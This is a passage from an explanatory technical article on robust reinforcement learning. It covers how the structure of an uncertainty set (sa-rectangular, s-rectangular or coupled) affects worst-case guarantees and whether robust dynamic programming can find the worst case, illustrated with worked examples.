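# How the structure of an uncertainty set shapes what robust reinforcement learning protects against

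## What does a robust Markov decision process guarantee?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. Most of its theory uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an environment whose state changes partly by chance and partly in response to the agent's actions. Planning with this model requires knowing how likely each action is to lead to each next state and how much reward follows. These probabilities and rewards usually have to be estimated from data, and the estimates contain errors. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model with a set of models, called the uncertainty set (or "ambiguity set" in many papers). The planner then looks for the plan with the best worst-case performance across the set.

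The shape of the uncertainty set determines what the plan protects against. One set may allow the model's errors to vary independently across states, while another may allow a large error in one state only if the errors in the others are small. The basic guarantee holds for both sets and has a two-line proof.

### Policies, values and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives the reward and moves to a next state $s'$ drawn from $P$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its return under the model $P$ is the expected discounted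 sum

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The value of a state is the same sum for an agent that starts there.

A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. Either may randomise, and a policy that never does is deterministic. When the model is known, neither memory nor randomisation helps. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the classical theorem that a single stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

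The return also equals the sum of $\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, where the occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each pair.

One of Grand-Clément's examples is small enough to work out by hand. It has a start state, a good state G and a bad state B. From the start, the first action leads to G with probability $p$ and to B otherwise, and the second action swaps the two probabilities. From G or B the agent always returns to the start. The reward is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere. Let $x$ be the probability that a stationary policy takes the first action. The agent then reaches G from the start with probability $g=xp+(1-x)(1-p)$, and the return from the start is $\gamma g/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ that is about $4.74\,g$, which is also the discounted occupancy of G because the only reward is the 1 received there. An agent that knows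 $p=0.65$ takes the first action every time and gets a return of 3.08.

### Planning for the worst model in the set

When $p$ is unknown, planning as if an estimate of it were true tends to yield a lower return than predicted. This is the optimizer's curse: a planner who picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate was too high. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give this as a motive for robust planning and add that in a sequential problem the mistaken belief continues to do harm throughout the planning period.

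The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set. It is common to picture a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, who has seen the policy, picks the model in $\mathcal{P}$ that hurts it most. The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return.

Suppose the data in the three-state example suggest $p=0.65$, but any value from 0.4 to 0.9 is plausible. A policy that always takes the first action reaches G with probability only 0.4 in the worst case, for a return of 1.89. Always taking the second action is worse, with a worst-case probability of 0.1. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin reaches G half the time whatever $p$ is, so the return is 2.37 under every model in the set. No stationary policy has a better worst case.

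Here memory starts to pay. Grand-Clément takes the same example with only two candidate models, $p=0$ and $p=1$. The best stationary policy is again the coin, at 2.37. A history-dependent policy can toss the coin once, see whether it ended up in G, and from then on repeat whichever action leads there. It earns 4.29 under both models. (This works only because $p$ stays fixed for the whole run.)

### The guarantee, and what it leaves out

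Let $P^\circ$ be the true model, $\hat\pi$ the policy the planner settles on, and $z$ its worst-case return over $\mathcal{P}$.

1. If $P^\circ$ lies in $\mathcal{P}$, then $R(\hat\pi,P^\circ)\ge z$, because a minimum over a set is no larger than the value at any of its members.
2. The bound therefore holds whenever the set contains the truth, so $\Pr[R(\hat\pi,P^\circ)\ge z]\ \ge\ \Pr[P^\circ\in\mathcal{P}]$.

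If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the return is thus at least $z$ with probability at least 95%. Grand-Clément leaves this as an exercise. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) based a method on this result. They derive a confidence region from a history of observations, then plan for the worst case over that region. Their 2010 working paper states the same result for a general confidence level $1-\beta$.

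The proof does not depend on $\hat\pi$ being optimal or on the shape of $\mathcal{P}$. A planner can therefore replace $\mathcal{P}$ with a larger, simpler set that contains it, and the bound stays valid, though $z$ may fall and cannot rise. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) does this when the learned set is too hard to solve. The set's structure therefore affects how high the guaranteed return is and whether it can be computed, but not whether the guarantee is true.

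The meaning of the 95% depends on whether the set is built with frequentist or Bayesian statistics (Petrik and Russell, 2019, *Beyond Confidence Regions*). In the frequentist reading, the true model is fixed and the dataset is random, so the 95% is how often the procedure succeeds over repeated datasets. In the Bayesian reading, the dataset is fixed, and the 95% is a probability over models given that dataset.

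Petrik and Russell also show that the guarantee does not require the uncertainty set to be a confidence region for the true model. A confidence region protects every policy and every value function simultaneously, but only the policy that the planner will deploy needs protection. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the value function and builds a set that is safe for that guess. It then solves the robust problem and checks whether the set is also safe for the resulting value function. If not, it rebuilds the set to be safe for that function too and repeats the process. The final set may well fail to contain the true model at the stated confidence, but the bound on the return still holds, usually with a higher $z$.

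The guarantee concerns expected return, so a single run can still go badly. It also applies only to models in the uncertainty set. Suppose a planner in the three-state example believes that $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The robust policy takes the first action every time and guarantees an expected return of 2.84. If $p$ is really 0.3, the expected return is 1.42. The theory doesn't limit how far the expected return can fall below $z$ when the true model is outside the set.

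A robust Markov decision process also does not guarantee a good return in the likely case. If the plausible range for $p$ is 0.4 to 0.9, the coin toss earns 2.37 under the best estimate, $p=0.65$, while the ordinary plan earns 3.08. The agent gives up 23% of its expected return in the case the data favour.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, measured this trade-off on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and take a payoff or pay to continue. At a confidence level of 95%, the robust policy returned about 15% less than the ordinary policy on the estimated model, but its worst-case return was more than two and a half times as high. Iyengar attributes this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states. The results come from three simulation runs, which Iyengar called preliminary. The first comparison uses the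 estimated model and the second uses the uncertainty set, so neither measures the return on the chain that generated the data.

*Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture slides by Wiesemann, reports performance on the real system in a cart-pole test, where the task is to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Ordinary planning on a fine grid of 50,625 states kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run. On a coarser grid of 10,000 states, ordinary planning kept it up for 2.45 seconds and robust planning for 15.77. When the error came from estimating the transitions, the figures were 4.68 seconds for ordinary planning and 15.76 for robust planning. In this task, robust planning kept the pole up several times as long as ordinary planning did with a flawed model, but only about half as long as planning with a good model.

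### Where the set comes from

So far, we have taken the uncertainty set as given. In practice, a planner usually starts from a nominal model, the single best estimate, and decides how far the true model might be from it.

The simplest uncertainty sets use intervals. For each transition, the planner counts how often it occurred and computes a confidence interval for its probability. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the standard method, which uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for a binomial proportion. For all the intervals to hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, the planner splits the allowed error evenly, so each interval may fail with probability at most $\delta$ divided by the number of transitions. With ten states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, there are 200 transition probabilities, and each interval must hold with probability 99.975%. A state-action pair that never occurs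 in the data gets the interval from 0 to 1, which correctly reflects the lack of data but usually makes $z$ much worse.

A second approach bounds the whole next-state distribution at once. The total-variation ball contains every distribution whose summed absolute difference from the nominal one stays below some radius (total variation proper is half that sum). For a ball centred on the observed frequencies, Petrik and Russell give a radius that works for any sample size. It can be written as

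$$\text{radius}=\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(S\ln 2+\ln(SA/\delta)\big)}{n_{s,a}}},$$

where $n_{s,a}$ is the number of observations of the pair, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. For ten states, two actions and 95% confidence the radius is 0.51 after 100 observations of a pair and 0.16 after 1,000, on a scale where 2 is the largest possible distance. The term $S\ln 2$ is expensive: to hold the radius fixed, the observations needed per pair grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. If the planner has prior knowledge to put into a Bayesian model, the smallest ball that holds enough of the posterior probability can be much tighter.

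Kullback–Leibler balls measure distance by relative entropy, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$, which is directly related to likelihood. Iyengar sets the radius to a quantile of the chi-square distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom, divided by $2n_{s,a}$. The chi-square approximation is a large-sample result, and the confidence level applies to each state-action pair separately. For a chain of 100 states with 95% confidence in each row, the chance that every ball contains its true distribution would be about 0.6% if the errors were independent. The two-line proof therefore no longer establishes 95% confidence that the return exceeds $z$, although the return may still exceed $z$ far more often than 0.6% of the time, because coverage is sufficient but not necessary.

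Wiesemann and colleagues avoid the row-by-row problem by building one confidence region for the entire model. It contains every model under which the observed history is nearly as likely as under the best-fitting one. Before seeing the data, the planner can also impose known structure, such as two transitions having the same unknown probability. The region reaches its stated coverage only in the limit of infinite data, and Wiesemann's slides add the condition that the data-collecting policy keeps visiting every state-action pair.

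The planner can also list scenarios, though how much confidence the list deserves depends entirely on who wrote it. Nilim and El Ghaoui note in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that listing $K$ candidate distributions for each row of the transition matrix multiplies the computation needed for planning by $K$, which is manageable when $K$ is moderate.

Researchers disagree about which of these is best. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that interval models can represent statistical error very poorly and lead to overly cautious policies. Their objection is to how low $z$ ends up; intervals with a proper error budget are still valid and widely used. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) extends the high-probability guarantee beyond finite state spaces, provided that the planner can tune the radius so that the set contains the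 true distribution with the desired confidence.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards

An uncertainty set can range over transition probabilities, rewards or both. The guarantee has the same form in each case, but the mathematics differs. When the transitions are known, each policy has a fixed occupancy measure, and its return is a sum of the rewards weighted by that measure. Raising the payoff of G by a tenth therefore raises the return of every policy in the three-state example by a tenth. Changing the transitions changes the occupancy measure itself. For example, an agent that must get through two uncertain steps in a row, with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, succeeds with probability $pp'$, and a route with more uncertain steps multiplies more probabilities. For a general set of transition models, even computing the worst-case return of one given policy can be intractable, and Grand-Clément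 therefore treats uncertain rewards as the easier case.

An agent with a wrong model of the dynamics misjudges what its actions will do, whereas an agent with a wrong reward may predict the consequences perfectly and still pursue the wrong ones, as in reward hacking.

### From polytopes to dynamic programming

The idea is almost as old as the theory of Markov decision processes. Silver's 1963 MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, considered both kinds of error. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, posed the max-min problem as a game and adapted policy iteration to solve it. They also considered an optimistic max-max version and a Bayesian one. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, used linear inequalities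 to describe the unknown distribution for each state-action pair, a form that suits confidence limits. In artificial intelligence, Givan, Leach and Dean introduced interval models in 1997 as bounded-parameter Markov decision processes. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, trace the modern field back to this work and to the interval Markov chains used in formal verification.

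Iyengar criticized earlier work on polytopes, which are sets defined by linear inequalities, for not explaining how to construct the polytope from data and for requiring at least ten times as much computation as the ordinary problem. The published version of Iyengar's report and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, both from 2005, addressed these problems. Each used sets with a statistical basis, such as Kullback–Leibler balls, and showed that a small change to ordinary dynamic programming solves the robust problem. In Iyengar's trials with 500 states and ten actions, robust value iteration took just under nine seconds, compared with just under five for the ordinary version. The speed depends on an assumption Iyengar called rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice at one state-action pair does not restrict its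 choices at any other pair.

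## What separates a rectangular set from a coupled one?

A transition model can be written as a table with one row for each state-action pair, where each row lists the probabilities of the possible next states. An uncertainty set is a collection of these tables. Whether the set is rectangular depends on which rows can appear together in the same table.

### Products over states and actions

Let $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ be the collection of rows that are possible for the pair $(s,a)$. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it contains every table that takes one row from each of these collections. In symbols, it is a Cartesian product:

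$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

Clopper–Pearson intervals and total-variation balls give sets of this form when the planner builds them pair by pair.

An s-rectangular set is a product over states only:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}.$$

Each member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ is a block of rows, one for each action in state $s$. The adversary can choose each state's block independently, but within a block the row for one action may restrict the row for another. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the reverse does not hold.

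In a coupled set, the choice of rows at one state restricts the choice at another, so the set is not a product over states. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) calls such uncertainty "coupled", while many other papers call it "non-rectangular". Ou and Bi note that researchers have not settled on a single definition of rectangularity. The product form above is the most popular one in work on robust Markov decision processes.

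Sa-rectangular, s-rectangular and coupled sets often differ only in which rows of the model share a limit on error. Ou and Bi describe sets in which each state-action pair has its own limit on how far its row may stray from the nominal row, which makes the set sa-rectangular. If all the actions in a state share one limit, the set is s-rectangular. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a coupled example, with a single limit on the distance between the whole model and the nominal one. If there are ten states with two actions each, every limit is 0.2 and distances add up across rows, the errors can total up to 4 in the sa-rectangular set, 2 in the s-rectangular set and 0.2 in the coupled set.

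Coupling also arises when several states depend on the same unknown quantity, such as the weather or the wear on a motor. Estimation from data can produce it too, as in the likelihood-based confidence region of Wiesemann and colleagues. The log-likelihood is a sum over the observed transitions, so the worse a row fits the data at one state, the better the rows at the other states must fit.

### Two crossings and the mixing test

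Suppose a river splits into two channels, and a robot has to cross both to collect a payoff of 1. If either crossing fails, the payoff is 0. Let $t$, between 0 and 1, be the unknown share of the water that flows through the first channel. More water makes a channel harder to cross, so the first crossing succeeds with probability $0.9-0.4t$ and the second with probability $0.5+0.4t$. The robot can instead stay on the bank for a guaranteed payoff of 0.35. The trip is short, so we ignore discounting.

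The uncertainty set contains one model for each value of $t$. It is coupled because the two success probabilities always add up to 1.4, so an adversary who picks 0.5 for the first crossing has to accept 0.9 for the second.

Grand-Clément gives a test that works for any set. A mixture of two models uses the first model's rows at some states and the second model's rows at the rest. The set is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every such mixture of its models. For sa-rectangularity, the choice between the two models is made for each state-action pair instead of each state. Checking mixtures of two models is enough, because repeated mixing can bring in rows from other models and eventually produce every combination.

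The set in the river example fails the test. Combining the first crossing from the model with $t=1$ and the second from the model with $t=0$ gives both crossings a success probability of 0.5, and no single value of $t$ gives this pair. A diagram of the problem usually allows a quicker check, also from Grand-Clément, which is to look for a parameter that affects the transitions out of two different states, or a constraint that links them.

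### What the rectangular extension adds

The rectangular extension of a set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The s-rectangular version contains every model that can be built by choosing, for each state, a block of rows that appears in some model in the original set. The sa-rectangular version is built the same way, but with a single row chosen separately for each state-action pair. A set equals its extension only if it is already rectangular.

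On a graph with one success probability on each axis, the river's coupled set is a line segment from $(0.9,0.5)$ to $(0.5,0.9)$. Its extension is the whole square in which both probabilities range from 0.5 to 0.9. (With only one way to cross each channel, the two versions of the extension coincide.)

Under the coupled set, the probability of getting across both channels is

$$(0.9-0.4t)(0.5+0.4t)=0.45+0.16\,t(1-t).$$

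This is lowest at $t=0$ and $t=1$, where it equals 0.45, and highest at $t=0.5$, where it equals 0.49. Even the lowest value is above 0.35, the value of staying on the bank, so the robust plan is to cross. Under the extension, the adversary can set both probabilities to 0.5, which lowers the worst case to $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. That is less than 0.35, so the robust plan is to stay on the bank.

The rectangular plan's caution has no benefit here, because staying yields 0.35, while crossing yields at least 0.45 under every model the planner considered possible before extending the set.

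The relative gap widens on longer routes. With ten crossings that alternate between the two types and depend on the same $t$, the coupled worst case is $0.45^5$, or about 0.018. The rectangular worst case is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Each extra pair of crossings multiplies the ratio of the coupled value to the rectangular one by 1.8.

Mannor and colleagues give the standard explanation for this excess caution. Using a set without coupling in effect means planning for all parameters to take their worst values at once. They say this rarely happens in practice. In the river example it cannot happen at all, because the water that leaves one channel enters the other.

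Their argument also applies to errors that could coincide but almost never do. Suppose ten crossings each have an independent 10% chance of being in bad condition. Every combination of good and bad is possible, so the set of combinations is a product set, but the chance that all ten are bad is one in ten billion. A planner can exclude that combination with almost no loss of confidence, for instance by capping the number of states that may depart from the nominal model, as Mannor and colleagues do. If there are two crossings, each with a nominal success probability of 0.9, and at most one may be bad, the worst case is again $0.9\times0.5=0.45$.

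Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the robot starts at one of the two channels with equal probability and needs to cross only that one. Its chance of success is the average of $0.9-0.4t$ and $0.5+0.4t$, which is 0.7 for every $t$. Under the rectangular extension, the worst case is 0.5.

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent can use this kind of cancellation as insurance. It starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the same unknown $p$, between 0 and 1, governs both. In the first state, the best action pays $1-p$ on average. In the second, the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble worth $2p-1$ on average. Considered alone, the gamble could lose 1, so a planner with the rectangular extension turns it down and can guarantee only 0 overall. A planner with the coupled set takes the gamble half the time. The expected payoff is then

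$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$, because the gamble pays best when the first state pays worst. The right action in the second state therefore depends on what could go wrong in the first, even though the agent visits only one of them.

The coupled set gives these better guarantees because it relies on an extra assumption, which may be false. If heavy rain fills both channels, each crossing may succeed with probability only 0.5. A robot that planned with the coupled set would then have an expected payoff of 0.25, well below the guaranteed 0.45. The rectangular extension includes this case, so a planner who is confident about the range of each error but is only guessing how the errors relate has good reason to prefer it.

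### When rectangularity costs nothing

Now let $t$ measure rainfall, so that both crossings succeed with probability $0.9-0.4t$. The set is still coupled, because taking the first probability from the dry model and the second from the wettest gives $(0.9,0.5)$, which no amount of rain produces. The extension is the same square, but its worst corner, $(0.5,0.5)$, now belongs to the coupled set, at $t=1$. Both sets therefore have a worst case of 0.25, and the robot stays on the bank under either one.

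The general condition is the simultaneous solvability property, from *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024). For a fixed policy, the rows that lower its return most can be found separately for each state. The rectangular extension always lets the adversary use these rows together. If one model in the original set already contains all of them, the original set and the extension give the same worst-case return. The property requires such a model to exist for every possible set of objectives at the states.

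They prove that among closed convex sets, only the s-rectangular ones have this property. A convex coupled set therefore always has some objective for which no single model is worst everywhere. In the rain example, one such objective rewards success at the first crossing and failure at the second, so the adversary would need heavy rain at one and dry weather at the other. Whether coupling matters in a given task thus depends on the rewards as well as the set.

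In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) give an example in which two states have one action each and share a single unknown transition row $w$, which lies in some collection $\mathcal{W}$. The uncertainty set consists of the pairs $(w,w)$, and its s-rectangular extension consists of all pairs $(w_1,w_2)$ with both rows in $\mathcal{W}$. They argue that rectangular sets may be very conservative when transitions depend on common factors like this.

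In this example, though, the extension is harmless as long as the reward does not depend on the next state. From both starting points, the adversary chooses the same row, the one that leads most often to the less valuable state. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider family of sets with shared factors. So a common cause alone does not make a rectangular set too pessimistic. The extra pessimism appears when the cause helps the agent in one place while hurting it in another.

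A set can also fail the mixing test for a trivial reason. Grand-Clément and colleagues take two uncertain probabilities, each either 0 or 1, include all four combinations, and add the midpoint $(0.5,0.5)$. Mixing the midpoint with $(0,0)$ gives $(0,0.5)$, which is not in the set, so the set is not rectangular. But one of the four combinations is always at least as bad for the agent as the midpoint, so adding the midpoint doesn't change any worst-case return.

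### Linked errors within one state

A single state is enough to show the difference between s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. Suppose the robot faces one channel with two fords. It knows that exactly one is passable, but not which one, and it receives a reward of 1 for crossing. The two possible models differ in which ford is passable. If the robot chooses a ford by tossing a fair coin, it crosses with probability 1/2 in both models.

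This set is s-rectangular because only one state is uncertain. Its sa-rectangular extension lets the two fords vary independently, so it includes a model in which both are impassable. The worst-case value is then 0 however the robot chooses a ford. If the robot can also stay on the bank for a value of 0.35, the s-rectangular planner still tosses the coin, while the sa-rectangular planner stays on the bank.

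The effect is milder in the three-state example with $p$ between 0.4 and 0.9, where the coin guarantees a return of 2.37. The sa-rectangular extension lets the first action succeed with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1 in the same model, although no single $p$ gives both. The coin's worst case then falls to 1.18, and the best plan becomes taking the first action every time, which guarantees 1.89.

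Ou and Bi describe the difference as one of timing. With an sa-rectangular set, it is as if the adversary saw the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities, so choosing actions at random doesn't protect the agent. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary has to choose the transition probabilities before the agent acts, so randomizing can help.

This also explains why randomising never raises the best worst-case return under sa-rectangularity. When the adversary chooses separately for each action, the worst-case value of a mixture is the weighted average of the actions' worst-case values. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the agent does at least as well by always taking the action with the highest worst-case value. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) contrasts this result with the s-rectangular case.

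Grand-Clément proves that randomising can help under any closed convex set that is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. For each such set, there are rewards and a starting state for which every deterministic policy has a worst case of 0, while choosing uniformly among the actions guarantees more than 0. The agent rarely needs to mix many actions. If a single unknown number describes everything that can vary in a state, as $p$ does above, mixing two actions is enough.

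*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that stationary randomised policies are sufficient under s-rectangularity. Grand-Clément's version of the theorem also requires the set to be convex. The three-state example with only the models $p=0$ and $p=1$ is s-rectangular but not convex, which is why a policy with memory could do better than the coin.

On a longer trip, the three structures give different guarantees. Suppose the robot has to cross two channels, each with a left and a right ford, and only one side is passable, the same one at both channels. If the robot tosses a coin once and uses the chosen side at both channels, it crosses both with probability 1/2. The s-rectangular extension drops the link between the channels, so the passable side can differ from one to the next. The robot's best strategy is then to toss a coin at each channel, which guarantees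 a probability of 1/4. The sa-rectangular extension also drops the link between the two fords at each channel, so both can be impassable and the guarantee is 0.

These numbers follow this order because a coupled set lies inside its s-rectangular extension, which lies inside its sa-rectangular extension. For any policy, the worst-case return therefore stays the same or falls from each set to the next larger one.

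That ordering applies to extensions of the same set and need not hold between sets built separately. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that sharing one error budget among a state's actions limits conservatism and typically leads to better policies, for example when the set comes from data. The effect depends on the size of the shared budget. Suppose a state has two actions, and the sa-rectangular set lets each row err by 0.2. A shared budget of 0.2 gives a smaller set, so the guarantee can only rise or stay the same. A shared budget of 0.4 gives a larger set, because it allows every model in the sa-rectangular set and also models in which a single row errs by 0.4. The guarantee can then only fall or stay the same, even though the set is s-rectangular.

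## Why does rectangularity make planning tractable?

The structure of an uncertainty set also determines how hard it is to find the worst model in it. The set usually contains infinitely many models, so a planner cannot try them one by one. If the set is rectangular, the planner can instead use dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

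### The adversary's decision process

Suppose the agent has committed to a stationary policy $\pi$. The only decisions left are the adversary's. In each state it picks a block of rows, which fixes both the agent's expected reward at that step and the probabilities of the next state. Grand-Clément shows that under s-rectangularity the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

- The states are the same as in the original problem.
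- The adversary's actions in state $s$ are the blocks in $\mathcal{P}_s$.
- The adversary's reward is the agent's expected reward at that step with the sign reversed.
- The process moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$.

A stationary deterministic policy for the adversary chooses one block for each state. If the set is s-rectangular, every combination of blocks is a model in the set, so finding the worst model for $\pi$ is the same as finding the adversary's best policy. In a coupled set some combinations are missing, so the adversary's best policy can be a model outside the set.

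The classical theorem about optimal policies now applies to the adversary, so one model in the set is the worst for $\pi$ from every starting state. The set has to be closed for a worst model to exist, but it does not have to be convex.

Finding the best policy for a known model is easy, but finding the worst model for a known policy can be NP-hard, even though the policy and the model enter the return in much the same way, as the two factors in $\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$. Grand-Clément traces this difference to the sets that the agent and the adversary choose from. The set of stationary policies is always a product over states, because what the agent does in one state never restricts what it may do in another. A rectangular uncertainty set is also a product over states, so the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently.

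### The robust Bellman operator

From here on, the reward may also depend on the next state, so we write it as $r(s,a,s')$. Let $v$ be a list of values, one for each state. The robust Bellman operator $T$ turns it into a new list:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{x}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a x(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Here $x$ is a probability distribution over the actions in state $s$. The bracket is the reward for reaching $s'$ plus the discounted value of $s'$. The agent picks $x$ to maximise the expected value of the bracket, and the adversary picks the block that minimises it. If we fix $x$ at $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ instead of maximising over it, the same formula evaluates the policy $\pi$.

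Applying $T$ to two different lists brings them closer together. Let $d$ be the largest difference between $v$ and $w$ at any state.

1. Replacing $v$ with $w$ changes each bracket by at most $\gamma d$, and so changes any average of the brackets by at most $\gamma d$.
2. For every $x$ and $P$, the sum computed with $v$ is therefore at most the sum computed with $w$, plus $\gamma d$.
3. Taking the minimum over $P$ and then the maximum over $x$ preserves this inequality, so $(Tv)(s)\le (Tw)(s)+\gamma d$.
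4. The same argument with $v$ and $w$ swapped gives the opposite bound, so $Tv$ and $Tw$ differ by at most $\gamma d$ at every state.

An operator with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, a list $v^\star$ with $Tv^\star=v^\star$, and repeated application leads there from any starting list. Robust value iteration does just that. It starts with any $v^0$ and sets $v^{t+1}=Tv^t$. Writing $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest absolute entry, the error shrinks geometrically:

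$$\|v^t-v^\star\|\le\gamma^t\,\|v^0-v^\star\|.$$

In the three-state example with $p$ between 0.4 and 0.9, if iteration starts from zero, the value of the start state is 0.45 after two iterations, 2.08 after twenty and 2.33 after forty. It converges to 2.37, the value that the coin toss guarantees.

The planner can decide when to stop without knowing $v^\star$. If one more iteration would change no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, then $v^t$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $v^\star$. The policy that attains the maxima in $Tv^t$ then has a worst-case value within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best that a stationary policy can achieve. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the iteration starts from zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, Grand-Clément's bound gives at most 70 iterations, and the policy's worst-case value is at most 0.18 below the best, where values can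 reach 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound rises to 922 iterations.

Rectangularity affects whether the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator is the worst-case value the planner wanted. The contraction proof doesn't use rectangularity, so the operator also has a fixed point for a coupled set, and value iteration finds it just as fast.

### Working backwards across the river

The two crossings, with success probabilities $0.9-0.4t$ and $0.5+0.4t$, show what goes wrong. Dynamic programming starts at the end of the trip.

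1. At the second channel, success is worth 1. The adversary picks $t=0$, and the value of standing at this channel is 0.5.
2. At the first channel, success leads to a state worth 0.5. The adversary picks $t=1$, and the value is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$.
3. Staying on the bank is worth 0.35, so the robot stays.

The adversary has used $t=0$ at one channel and $t=1$ at the other. No model in the coupled set allows this, and the true worst case for crossing is 0.45. The calculation cannot enforce the same $t$ at both channels, because each step minimises over the rows for one state and keeps only the resulting value.

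The operator therefore gives the same result for a coupled set as for its s-rectangular extension. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any uncertainty set, the fixed point of the operator's evaluation version is the policy's worst-case value over the extension. So robust value iteration on a coupled set still gives a valid guarantee, though it may be much lower than necessary.

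### What a planner gains from a convex rectangular set

If the set is closed, convex and s-rectangular, the fixed point gives the best worst-case return over all policies, including those with memory. Some stationary policy attains it, and the same policy is optimal from every start, so the planner does not need to know where the agent will begin. The order of play doesn't matter either. Write $\underline{R}(\pi)$ for the worst-case return of a policy, and $\overline{R}(P)$ for the best return open to an agent that knows the model is $P$. Then

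$$\max_{\pi}\,\underline{R}(\pi)\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\,\overline{R}(P).$$

This equality is called strong duality. On the left side, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary chooses a model, and on the right side the order is reversed. The agent can't do worse by moving second, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Strong duality means that the agent gains nothing from seeing the model before choosing a policy.

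The standard minimax theorems do not prove this directly, because they require the return to be suitably curved in the policy and in the model. It generally is not, since the effects of both compound over time. Within a single application of $T$, however, the sum is linear in $x$ for fixed $P$ and linear in $P$ for fixed $x$. One of the proofs in Grand-Clément's notes uses this linearity. With the values held at $v^\star$, a minimax theorem gives the adversary an optimal block in each state, which it could announce in advance without losing anything. Rectangularity guarantees that these blocks form a model $P^\star$ in the set, and no policy can achieve more than $v^\star$ against it.

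Because of the same model, $P^\star$, remembering past states and actions cannot improve the best worst-case return. A history-dependent policy's worst-case return is at most its return under $P^\star$, and because $P^\star$ is a single known model, some stationary policy is optimal for it.

In the three-state example, $P^\star$ has $p=0.5$, which is inside the interval from 0.4 to 0.9. At this value, both actions reach the good state half the time, so every policy earns 2.37. For a fixed policy, at least one extreme point of the set is always a worst model, but a single model that limits the return of every policy may lie in the interior.

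This is why convexity matters. If only $p=0$ and $p=1$ are possible, the set is still s-rectangular but no longer contains the model with $p=0.5$. An agent that knows $p$ can reach the good state every time and earn 4.74, but the best stationary policy guarantees only 2.37, so strong duality fails. The policy with memory from the earlier example does better than any stationary policy, guaranteeing 4.29.

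Robust value iteration on the two-model set still returns the coin toss, which is the best stationary policy, but it can't find the better policy with memory. It finds the best stationary policy because a stationary policy has the same worst-case return over an s-rectangular set as over the set's convex hull, which adds every weighted average of the models in the set.

### Deterministic and randomised plans

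For an sa-rectangular set, the operator simplifies to

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

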